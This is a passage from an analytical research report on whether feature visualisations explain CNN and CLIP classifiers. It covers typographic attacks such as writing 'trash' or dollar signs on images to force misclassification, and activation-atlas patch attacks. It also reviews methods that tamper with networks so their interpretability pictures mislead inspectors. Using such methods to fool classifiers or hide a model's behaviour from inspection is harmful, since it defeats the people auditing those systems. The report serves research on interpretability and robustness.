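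A simpler objective would add $w^{\top}g(x)$ without the gradient, but this would reward anything on the theme, so a text facet could fill up with letters that have no effect on the neuron. The researchers found that including the gradient gave far better pictures, and they think this is because it filters out the parts of $g(x)$ that don't contribute.

The researcher still chooses the theme, so the pictures are weaker evidence than they look. With a text facet, the optimisation will push the image towards something like text even for a neuron that hardly responds to writing. Rendering real words as images and measuring the neuron's activation is a more direct test, and it also gives an attacker a list of words to try.

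### Which neurons support a class

An attacker also needs to know which class a neuron supports, and the weights of a linear probe make this easy to see. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse probe that uses only three neurons per ImageNet class on average. The correct class was among its top five answers 56.4% of the time. That is poor for a classifier but far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so a few neurons per class carry a lot of information.

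In zero-shot classification there is an extra step between the neurons and the logit. The last convolutional layer has a vector $x_i$ for each position in the image, and CLIP combines these with attention, which gives each position a weight $A_i$. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the image. With $W_v$ and $W_o$ as fixed matrices, the image embedding before rescaling is

$$y = W_o W_v \sum_i A_i x_i$$

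If all positions had the same vector $x_{\text{img}}$, the attention weights would make no difference, and $y$ would be $W_oW_v\,x_{\text{img}}$. Taking the dot product with the text embedding $x_{\text{text}}$ then gives, for a single matrix $W$,

$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

This form is called bilinear because the numerator is linear in either the image vector or the text vector when the other is fixed. For a fixed text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight per neuron, so someone can type "a photo of a piggy bank" and see which neurons support it. They can also search for the text that best matches a given neuron. For a neuron that responds to sleepy faces, this search produced a string beginning "in a deep sleep".

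Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme". They checked it on sentences about emotions. For example, in the weights, "bored" combines a neuron for relaxation with one for grumpiness. For each emotion they displayed, they fed the model a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron, and confirmed that the logit for the emotion word went up. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the logit, since nothing else changed.

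But the approximation holds when the vector is much the same at every position, which is nearly true of a blank image. In a typographic attack, the positions differ a great deal because a few contain writing and the rest contain an apple or a dog, and the attention weights determine how much the writing counts. The bilinear form can suggest which word might support which class, but not whether a note in one corner will be enough to change the classification.

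### From a written word to a class

With these pieces, the route from a word to a wrong class has four steps. Take a photograph of a dog with dollar signs written across it:

1. The dollar signs activate the finance neuron, which stays mostly inactive for an ordinary photograph of a dog.
2. The finance neuron also responds to piggy banks, so the class "piggy bank" has a positive weight on it.
3. The logit for "piggy bank" rises by roughly that weight multiplied by the increase in activation.
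4. If the rise is larger than the dog's lead, "piggy bank" becomes the top class.

OpenAI reports that this attack does make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

As a pasted baseball gets bigger, it raises the score for "baseball", which competes with the attacker's target class. Writing usually doesn't have this problem, since the word "trash" supports the target class and ImageNet has no class for dollar signs. More or larger writing should therefore mostly help the attack, at least until a class such as "web site" or "menu" takes over.

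OpenAI describes the attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but the dollar signs must also change many other activations, and the attack's success doesn't show how much of the effect comes from that neuron. Someone could test this by adding the dollar signs while holding the neuron, number 1330, at its original value. If CLIP still chose "piggy bank", the picture of that neuron would have led to a working attack without fully explaining why it works.

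OpenAI also expects similar but less obvious attacks that use no text. Some of CLIP's neurons link concepts in ways that reflect prejudice in the captions, such as a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism and an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America. An image could trigger such an association without anyone intending an attack.

### Handwritten labels

Goh and colleagues began by attaching wrong handwritten labels to several household items and photographing them. They used both linear probes and zero-shot classification to see which ImageNet class CLIP gave each item. The labels often changed the class.

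Whether "iPod" is an error for an apple with a label reading "iPod" depends on how the classifier is used. The word is in the picture, and none of the available classes describes an apple with a label on it. A person captioning the photograph might well mention the iPod, but someone using the classifier to sort fruit or filter images would call it an error.

*Pixels still beat text*, an independent zero-shot test, used cutouts of handwritten class names pasted onto images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP classified 87.37% of the test images correctly without the cutouts, and all of them correctly when the name of the correct class was pasted on. This suggests that writing can settle the cases where the object alone isn't clear enough. Because the pasted names matched the objects, this result doesn't measure how often a wrong label changes the classification.

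### A thousand images

Since labelling objects by hand is slow, the researchers automated the attack. They took 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and wrote the attack text on each one eight times, in the same font and at the same arbitrary positions. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's top class to the target class, so images the model already assigned to the target didn't count as successes.

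In one example, the model's top class for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at only 17.5%. After the researchers added the word "pizza", the model gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" were also among the leading classes. The word seems to have activated something related to food in general, as one would expect if the attack works through neurons that respond to a whole topic.

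With a linear probe on RN50x4, they report these results:

| Text written on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues report a slightly higher success rate for their best attacks, 97%, with about 7% of the pixels changed. They consider this competitive with the adversarial patches of Brown and colleagues, though those were tested on a different model.

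With 1,000 images, chance would move these rates by about three percentage points at most, so the differences between the words are real for this font and layout. They don't necessarily reflect how strongly each word activates its neuron. ImageNet has several kinds of shark and cat, and "shark" or "meow" may often have raised the score of the wrong one. An image whose label changed from "dog" to "tiger shark" would count as a failed attack here, even though the writing had misled the classifier.

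The success rates also differ from the loss of accuracy, because changing one wrong class to another counted as a success. Before the attack, the probe classified 74.2% of the images correctly, so about a quarter already had a wrong class. That accuracy is four points below the score Radford and colleagues reported for a linear probe on the same model. A sample of 1,000 would rarely differ that much by chance, so the two teams probably trained their probes somewhat differently.

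Covering up the object can't explain these results. If the writing worked only by hiding part of a dog, the errors would spread over many classes, but writing "trash" produced "waste container" 95% of the time.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the linear probe learned from writing in the training photographs. Some waste containers have "trash" printed on them, and some piggy banks have dollar signs. The probe could rely on neurons that respond only to the writing, and the attack would then work even if no neuron responded to both the word and the object. This is much less likely for "meow", since few photographs of Siamese cats contain the word. The "meow" attack may therefore be the best evidence that the word and the animal share features, although its success rate of 46.5% is only the third highest in the table.

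The typographic attack was harder to pull off than the activation-atlas patches, which succeeded on about 40% of images but only had to change one class into a similar one. The word "trash" had to make CLIP classify photographs from across ImageNet as waste containers. The two attacks also targeted very different models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in success rates comes from the kind of attack.

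The figure of 7% to 8% of pixels changed somewhat understates how visible the attack is, because it counts only the pixels in the letters. Eight copies of a word spread over an image are far more noticeable than one small sticker. The success rates also don't measure how often a single handwritten note would work. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) still list typographic attacks as a problem for CLIP and similar models. The weakness also matters beyond classification because, as *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) points out, image generators and larger vision-language models use CLIP.

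### The Stroop effect

Goh and colleagues compare these errors with the Stroop effect in psychology. People are slower and make more mistakes in naming the colour of a word's ink when the word is the name of a different colour, such as "blue" in red ink. The researchers gave CLIP images of this kind and had it choose a colour by zero-shot classification. It made many errors when the word and the ink did not match.

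People in a Stroop experiment mostly still answer correctly, and the conflict mainly slows them down. CLIP does the same amount of computation for every image, so it cannot slow down on a hard one, and difficulty can show up only as a wrong answer.

The people also know to ignore the word, but CLIP had no such instruction. Goh and colleagues used the caption "my favorite word, written in the color _____" with each colour filled in. For an image of the word "blue" in red ink, the caption ending in "red" describes the ink, but the one ending in "blue" contains the word in the image. Neither caption specifies which word the image shows, so CLIP's training on captions gives it some reason to prefer "blue". A fairer test would add "the word blue, written in red" and "the word red, written in blue" to the choices, because both contain the same two colour names. If CLIP still failed, its problem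 would be connecting each colour name with its role in the image. If it succeeded, the original errors would have come largely from the choice of captions.

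## Do feature pictures show what drives a classifier?

Carter and colleagues saw what could be baseball stitching or a shark's mouth in an activation-atlas icon. Goh and colleagues looked at pictures of CLIP's neuron 1330 and concluded that it responds to money. For the attacks to work as intended, the feature had to respond to what people saw in the picture, and that response had to raise the target class's score. Researchers have tested the first requirement much more than the second, mostly on ImageNet classifiers and for purposes other than designing attacks.

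### What one extreme picture leaves out

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, which *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises, is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, so each neuron contributes to several features.

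Optimisation tends to produce a picture of whichever of these things activates the neuron most, and that may not be what the neuron mostly responds to in practice. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on one photograph in 1,000, all of cats, and 4 on one in 50, all of cars. The optimised picture will probably show a cat. But averaged over all photographs, cats contribute 9/1,000 = 0.009 to the activation and cars contribute 4/50 = 0.08. If the neuron feeds into a class score with a fixed weight, cars account for about nine times as much of its average effect on that score as cats do.

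Real neurons seem to be like this. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that caused lower activations were often very different from the top ones and could not be reliably predicted from them. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts instead of a single concept.

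Another response is to make several pictures per neuron, one for each type of feature that activates it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune with a 2016 method that does this. An activation atlas avoids part of the problem in a different way, by starting from activation vectors that real photographs produced. This mattered for the baseball attack, which exploited the kind of second meaning that a single optimised picture tends to hide.

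There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, treat a unit (a neuron or a channel) as a function $f$ and suppose that someone knows the inputs where it is largest and smallest, along with its values there. How well can that person predict $f(x)$ for a new input? Guessing the midpoint every time gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

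They prove that no method of interpreting the two pictures has a better guarantee. For any method and any unit, another unit has exactly the same pictures, and the method is wrong about that second unit by at least this much on some input. This is true even if we know the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

But the proof covers a worst case. It doesn't show how often trained networks contain such units, and pictures could still be a good guide to most of the units people look at.

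### What people can predict from the pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict activations in InceptionV1 from example images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map (one neuron's copies across all positions) and nine that activated it weakly. The images were either real photographs or pictures optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the feature map more. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took one photograph from each extreme of activation.

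In the first experiment, ten participants were correct 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images scored close to that. In a second experiment, 23 participants were correct 72% of the time with optimised pictures and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% for an optimised picture and 73% for a photograph.

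If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of $a$ means they knew it in a share $2a-1$ of the trials. That share is 64% for the optimised pictures in the first experiment, but only 30% for a single picture. An atlas has one icon per cell, so the 30% figure is the closer comparison, although an atlas icon depicts a whole vector rather than one feature map.

Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference wasn't significant. So inexperience and an unlucky choice of feature maps don't seem to explain the gap between optimised pictures and photographs.

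Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks, which have more neurons to share out among their features, are easier to interpret. They used much the same task on 767 units from nine models, and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Photographs also helped people more than optimised pictures did in every model where the researchers compared them.

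Two of their findings are more encouraging for the attacks in this report. GoogLeNet, the network Carter and colleagues used in the baseball case, was relatively easy to interpret. In the CLIP models, unlike most of the others, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones, and Goh and colleagues took their neurons from the last convolutional layer.

The pictures helped less in a harder version of the test. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, but chose the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell close to 50% when optimised pictures were the guide. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than nearly all others, so the pictures were of little use outside a very narrow range of activations.

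This matters less to an attacker than to someone who wants to understand the network. An attacker can choose an object that activates the feature as strongly as possible, or write a word eight times, so the feature picture mainly needs to be accurate for extreme activations. But a small object in a large photograph may not produce an extreme activation.

The 82% on the two-choice task may overstate how much people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that people can solve some trials by grouping the images by meaning. In its example, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect corn, but it is still hard to tell what it does detect. But part of the pictures' weakness may come from the particular method used to make them. In an experiment with 174 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that people predicted activations better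 from pictures made with a newer method, MACO, than from pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method.

Another way to check an interpretation of a neuron is to describe it in words and ask people whether the description fits the neuron's top images. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) considers this flawed, partly because it doesn't measure whether everything that fits the description activates the neuron, which is what matters for an attack. Even if the top images all contain stitching, knowing this doesn't help an attacker if most stitched objects don't activate the neuron.

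### Changing the picture but not the classifier

Several groups have changed a unit's feature picture without changing the unit's behaviour, which should be hard to do if the picture shows how the unit behaves.

Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose $F$ is the activation of a unit for feathers and $D$ that of a unit for doughnuts. A separate classifier $E$ outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that comes from feature visualisation. The circuit produces a new unit whose activation amounts to

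$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max\big(0,\, F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation the second term is zero, and the resulting picture shows a doughnut. The classifier is easy to train because optimised images look so unlike photographs at every stage of the process, and it was right 99.49% of the time.

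Their second method needs no classifier. They added "silent" units to a ResNet-50. These units never activate on natural images but do activate on optimised ones, which produce much larger activations. The feature pictures for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, but the network's accuracy didn't change.

Somebody who inspects the network could notice the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by fine-tuning the existing weights. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and follows the gradient, so they changed the gradient along its likely route. If $q$ is the image under construction and $q^t$ the picture they wanted people to see, they trained the unit so that, in this region,

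$$\nabla f(q) = \gamma\,(q^t - q)$$

with $\gamma$ a positive constant. Each step then moves the image towards $q^t$. A second part of the training objective kept activations on real photographs close to their original values. In one ResNet-50, the picture for "wolf spider" came to resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

Dataset examples can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned AlexNet to reduce each channel's activation on its top ten photographs while keeping the network's outputs the same, and other photographs took their place. In another version, they pushed photographs of goldfish to the top for many channels in a layer.

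| Method | Change to the network | Optimised picture | Top photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added circuit (Geirhos and colleagues) | New units and a classifier | Any chosen picture | Nearly unchanged | 69.1% to 68.7% |
| Silent units (Geirhos and colleagues) | New units | Nearly identical for a whole layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gradient Slingshots (Bareeva and colleagues) | Fine-tuned weights | Resembles a chosen image | Mostly unchanged | 76.1% to 75.1% |
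| Push-down and push-up (Nanfack and colleagues) | Fine-tuned weights | Largely unchanged | Replaced | Less than half a point lost |

These manipulations show different things. After the goldfish attack, the dataset examples are still accurate because goldfish do activate those channels most, but we can't infer the rest of the neuron's behaviour from them. With the added circuit, the optimised picture doesn't show what the unit responds to in any photograph.

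The table suggests a simple defence: compare both kinds of picture and be suspicious if they disagree. Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking the top photographs to detect their own attack. Of the photographs in the "wolf spider" neuron's top 100 before or after the manipulation, 56% were there both times. However, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes ProxPulse, a method that changes both the optimised pictures and the top photographs, again without loss of accuracy. At least half of the channels in each layer of the circuit behind the manipulated unit stayed the same, so tracing the circuit might still reveal something both kinds of picture hide.

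### Networks nobody has tampered with

Carter, Goh and their colleagues had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the networks they studied. The manipulated networks show that feature pictures can fail to match what drives a classifier, but they don't show whether ordinary training produces the same mismatch.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1. They fed optimised pictures of the final class units back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so the activations from an optimised picture of "cat" were no closer to those from a cat photograph than the activations from a pizza photograph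 would be. The score rose in the last third.

An ordinary network processes feature pictures differently from photographs, but the pictures may still show correctly what a unit responds to. The unit for "feather" responds to photographs of feathers, and its optimised picture can show feathers, even if the picture and the photographs activate the unit through different parts of the network. The baseball icon came from mixed5b, in the last third of the network, but the test covered pictures of classes, not atlas icons. The main risk for an attack is that a real object may look like the picture to a person but activate different parts of the network.

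Having to choose among pictures from repeated runs is another source of doubt. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, different runs consistently produced something face-like, but the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most recognisable. The paper recommends inspecting several runs and choosing a representative picture, which is sensible when the region's function is already known. But with an unfamiliar neuron, someone who picks the clearest picture may be picking the one that fits their guess.

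### From a response to a decision

Even a perfectly accurate feature picture shows only how the image causes the activation, not how the activation affects the class. Readers can easily mistake a study of one of these causal steps for a study of both.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the first step. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a different square in each copy. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People then chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's head, for example, should choose the copy where the head is visible.

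| What participants saw first | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 67% |
| Other reference images, including photographs | 66% to 67% |

Each condition had 50 participants. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. So the pictures helped only a little, and no more than photographs did. This casts some doubt on the usual argument for optimisation, that it separates what causes a response from what merely appears alongside it. However, the squares were all the same size and often couldn't isolate a feature precisely.

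Image editing allows a cleaner test of the same step. In *LINE* (2026), a generative model removed a single object from a photograph and left the rest of the scene in place. When it removed a steam train, the activation of a ResNet-50 neuron that LINE had labelled "steam train" fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence for the label, at least in that photograph, but it doesn't establish that the neuron affects which class the network chooses.

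For the second step, the most direct test is to change the activation itself. The effect of neuron $i$ on class $c$ is the difference between the logit with the activation as it is and the logit with the activation set to zero:

$$E_i = z_c(h) - z_c(h \text{ with } h_i = 0)$$

The gradient attributions in an activation atlas estimate the contribution of an activation $h_i$ to a class logit $z_c$ as $h_i\,\partial z_c/\partial h_i$, which is exact if the logit is a linear function of that activation. *Cause and Effect* (2021) warns that representing part of a network by its gradient alone can be misleading.

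Attribution can misjudge a neuron's effect when a pooling step keeps only the larger of two activations. Suppose the logit is $z = \max(h_1, h_2)$, with $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 4.9$. The gradient is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, so their attributions are 5 and 0. But setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the logit by only 0.1, because the logit then equals $h_2$. And an attacker who raises $h_2$ to 8 raises the logit by 3, even though that neuron's attribution was zero. The smoothed gradient that Carter and colleagues used should split the attribution between the two neurons, but it is still an estimate made at one point, and an attack often moves the activations far from that point.

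The evidence for the attacks in this report is stronger than this might suggest. For the baseball, the attribution at mixed5b is exact, so if the ball activates the feature, the shark logit rises. For CLIP, Goh and colleagues directly raised the activations of some emotion neurons and the matching logits rose, but they used blank images and did not do this for the finance neuron.

But we can't assume that a neuron matters because we can interpret it. Borowski and colleagues mention a 2018 suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that easily understood units matter less to a network. Related evidence comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in language models. On most tasks, intervening on the neurons that the descriptions picked out had about as much effect as intervening on random ones. The exception was neurons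 for numerical expressions, which had more effect than random ones. The study found no task where changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

### What a working attack checks

Much of this criticism matters less for the attacks, because an attacker uses the picture only to get an idea, then tests that idea by checking the classifier's answer on an ordinary photograph. The test involves no optimised images or gradients, so their faults don't affect it. If the picture is wrong, the object it suggested probably won't change the answer, and the attacker has lost a few minutes. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and the attacks use it only to explore.

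The test also covers both causal steps at once, because a prediction could fail at either one. For example, somebody might predict from a picture that adding a baseball will change the classifier's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark". With 1,000 possible classes, correctly predicting the new label is better evidence than only seeing the label change.

A manipulated network illustrates how an attack could test a feature picture. Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it with false labels, so that it classified every assault rifle as "non-weapon". They then altered the network so that the picture of its "assault rifle" feature showed a gentoo penguin. An attacker who believed the picture might paste a penguin into a photograph of another weapon, hoping to get "non-weapon". But the feature was still poor at telling penguins from other images, ranking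 a penguin above a random other image about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. The attack would probably fail, which would give the attacker reason to doubt the picture.

The less likely an attack was to succeed if the feature picture was wrong, the more its success supports the picture. Pasting any object into an image can change the predicted class if the prediction was already uncertain, which is why Carter and colleagues compared their patches with random noise. The number of attempts matters too. If a person tries 20 objects, and each has a 5% chance of working for reasons unrelated to the picture, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Anyone using the successes as evidence about the pictures therefore needs to know how many attempts failed, even though those failures may matter little to the attacker.

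A successful attack also doesn't identify the feature responsible, because a baseball has properties besides its stitching and changes thousands of activations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations of vision models to be understandable, open to controlled experiments and precise enough for interventions on the model's behaviour. Pasting in a baseball is an experiment on the image, but it doesn't precisely change the feature. As with the finance neuron, a better test would be to paste in the ball while holding the feature at its original value. If that stopped the attack, and raising the feature's value without a ball reproduced it, the explanation would be much better supported.

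Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. The feature picture may have been wrong, the added object may have been too small, or the original class may have scored too far above the target class. An attacker can try another photograph, but a researcher who blamed the feature picture for every failure would underestimate how accurate these pictures are.

The reply is weakest for someone who wants to find all the flaws in a network. A misleading picture can lead an attacker to try something that doesn't work, but it can also hide something that does. In the weapon detector, the useful attack was to add an assault rifle to a photograph of another weapon, and nobody would think of that from a picture of a penguin. An accurate picture can also leave a flaw hidden if the flaw involves one of a neuron's weaker responses or a pattern that people can't recognise. Nobody tries the attacks that would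 exploit these hidden flaws, so they don't show up as failed attempts. To count them, researchers need networks with deliberately planted flaws.

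## Did the pictures predict the attacks?

A working attack can be evidence that a feature picture is accurate even if nobody needed the picture to find the attack. Someone might paste baseballs into whale photographs, notice that the classifier labels them as sharks, and only afterwards find the matching icon in an atlas. The icon would be just as accurate, but claim (4), that the picture was needed to find the flaw, would be false. Anyone hoping to find flaws before attackers do would then have less reason to study such pictures.

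### Suggestion, refinement and explanation

Inspecting a network can suggest, refine or explain an attack. It suggests one when a person sees something odd inside the network and thinks of an attack they hadn't considered. It refines one when they already suspect that some kind of attack will work and inspection supplies a detail, such as which word to write. It explains one when the attack has already worked and they look inside to find out why.

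Whether the pictures predicted an attack can depend on how broadly we describe it. A researcher could suspect from CLIP's answers that writing on an object can fool it, and still get from a neuron the idea for a specific attack, such as adding three dollar signs to a picture of a dog so that CLIP labels it a piggy bank.

Suggestion is also weaker than claim (4), because a picture can suggest an attack that someone would soon have found anyway. Taken literally, no picture is ever needed, since a patient enough attacker could try every possible image. A more useful version of the claim is that the picture saves work. Let $p$ be the share of guesses from pictures that turn out to work, and $q$ the share for guesses from a search that ignores the internals. If testing a guess takes time $t$, and getting a guess from a picture takes an extra time $L$, the average time per working attack is

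$$T_{\text{pictures}} = \frac{L+t}{p}, \qquad T_{\text{search}} = \frac{t}{q}$$

Suppose that one in 5 guesses from an atlas works, against one in 500 objects picked at random (these numbers are invented). If a person needs ten minutes to come up with a guess and a computer needs two seconds to test a random object, finding a working attack takes about 50 minutes with the atlas and about 17 with random search. Each guess from the atlas is a hundred times more likely to work, but random search is still quicker overall because each try is 300 times faster.

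To estimate $p$ we need a count of the guesses that failed, and to estimate $q$ someone has to run the search. Neither number shows whether a picture suggested an attack or only explained it afterward. The best evidence for that would be a dated note, written before the test, that names the object or word to add and the class it should produce. If the note also recorded whether the researcher already suspected this kind of attack, it would show whether the picture suggested the idea or refined it. Memory is a poor substitute, because a person who knows that a baseball works will easily see stitching in a blurry red icon.

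Neither team reports having kept such a record, and neither reports how many of its guesses from pictures failed.

### The patches from the atlas

The atlas is still a fairly convincing case of pictures suggesting attacks. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* states that the technique revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". This is the researchers' own account, but it fits the rest of the article, and it is hard to see how else someone trying to make a whale look like a shark would have thought of adding a baseball.

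The activation-atlas paper cites the computed stickers of Brown and colleagues from 2017, so the researchers already knew that a small addition can change the predicted class. The atlas gave them the idea that an unrelated everyday object might do it, and which object to use.

The noodles are a weaker case, because a cook who had never heard of neural networks might well name them when asked how a wok differs from a frying pan. OpenAI wrote that atlases let people discover "unanticipated issues". That phrase describes the baseball and the steam locomotive better than the noodles, although OpenAI chose the noodles as its example.

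Even for the baseball, the researchers may not have needed the picture. The atlas also includes numerical attributions. Someone could take the activation vectors that strongly support "great white shark", list the other classes each one supports, and look for one that doesn't belong. They would find "baseball". The same procedure should produce "steam locomotive" for "scuba diver" and "carbonara" for "wok". It works in these cases because each object has an ImageNet class of its own or is very close to one. If a feature responds to something that has no class, a list of class names won't help much, but a picture might. The researchers could also see from the picture that the stitching resembles teeth, which gave them a reason for the error that a list could not.

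Because the objects are ImageNet classes, a search that ignores the network's internals could probably have found them too. It could use ten photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, paste an object from every class into each photograph, one at a time, and record the classifier's answers. This would take 10 million images, ten times as many as the researchers used for the atlas, and would cover every target class at once. Ten photographs are too few to measure a success rate, but a patch that works on 40% of images would fail on all ten less than 1% of the time. A second round on more photographs could remove patches that succeeded by chance.

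Carter and colleagues also expected a different approach to be better at finding patches systematically, which is consistent with their claim that the atlas revealed the patches. A brute-force search like the one above is easy to program once someone thinks to paste unrelated objects into photographs and count the errors, but in 2019 they had no particular reason to do so until they saw the icons. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* described an automated method three years later, when the method's designers already knew what to look for. The method uses the network's internals, but no person has to look at pictures of them to come up with a patch.

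### Who thought of writing on things

In the main text of their article, Goh and colleagues present the typographic attack as an idea they got from studying CLIP's features. They note how strongly its multimodal neurons react to text, ask whether handwriting alone could fool the model, and describe their labelled household items as a test of that hypothesis. The press reported it the same way. In *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) reported the researchers as saying that their methods "had uncovered" the weakness.

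The list of author contributions at the end of the article complicates the answer. It credits Alec Radford with first observing that CLIP was learning to read, and with proposing typographic attacks as a research direction "upon the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images". Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron while looking at dataset examples. Chelsea Voss then tested the attacks with linear probes and zero-shot classification, and confirmed that they were real. She also proposed looking for attacks "in the wild" and found some that worked on the zero-shot classifier.

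So Radford proposed the attack before Voss measured it, and the neurons were more than an explanation added afterward. But the list leaves out how the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Inspection suggested the attack if somebody noticed this by looking at neurons and the classes they support, but only refined the idea if somebody noticed it in the model's answers. The list has no dates, and Radford advised Goh every week, so even the people involved may not be able to tell which happened.

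Refinement has some support, because even without examining its neurons, people could tell that CLIP reads. Before the article on neurons came out, a paper by Radford and colleagues had measured how well CLIP classifies images of sentences. Someone who knows that an image classifier can read might naturally wonder what happens when the writing in an image doesn't match the object. The order of the main text is weak evidence against refinement, because scientists usually arrange an article to make the argument easy to follow, not to record how they reached it.

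Other people soon worked on the same weakness by looking at the model's outputs. In an example from *Pixels still beat text*, which appeared about two months after CLIP's release, the word "bird" on a picture of a dog makes CLIP answer "bird". Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, added what they call conceptual and iconographic attacks to the typographic kind, and demonstrated them by showing CLIP's false or absurd classifications. However, both came out around the time of the article on neurons or just after it, and the subtitle of *Reading Isn't Believing* refers to multimodal neurons. They are evidence that people could continue this research without inspecting neurons, but not that anyone would have started it without doing so.

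Image generation gave a different kind of hint. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found that images generated from text prompts show how CLIP entangles written words with the things they name. Someone who asked for a picture of an object and got an image containing its written name would have good reason to suspect a typographic weakness. Generating images is only partly an alternative to inspecting features, because if the generator adjusts an image until CLIP gives it a high score for the prompt, the result is close to a feature visualisation of that score.

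Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that neural networks might have "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing". The typographic weakness shows up clearly when a tester writes on the images, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy didn't reveal it because few of those photographs contain a misleading label. As with the baseball, thinking of the test was much harder than running it.

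### Words from neurons and words from a list

The choice of attack words is better evidence about claim (4), because Goh and colleagues used two methods on the same model. They looked through the neurons by hand for ones that seemed sensitive to particular kinds of text, and found the attacks on "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat" that way. They also ran a brute-force search through all the ImageNet class names for short ones that work as attacks by themselves. The search produced "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

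The words chosen from neurons did not clearly succeed more often than those found by the search. Against a linear probe, the three neuron-guided words had success rates from 36% for the dollar signs to 95% for "trash", while "shark", which came from the search, had 62%. The best attack overall reached 97%, higher than any of the three, so it probably came from the search, unless that figure is for zero-shot classification.

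The comparison somewhat favors the search, which could try up to 1,000 names and keep the best. But the researchers also selected the neuron-guided words, and they don't report how many they tried and dropped. The layer they studied has 2,560 neurons. Finding three attacks by looking through a large share of them isn't obviously faster than running a short program that tries every class name. However, the researchers were already looking through the neurons for other reasons, so the attacks took little extra work.

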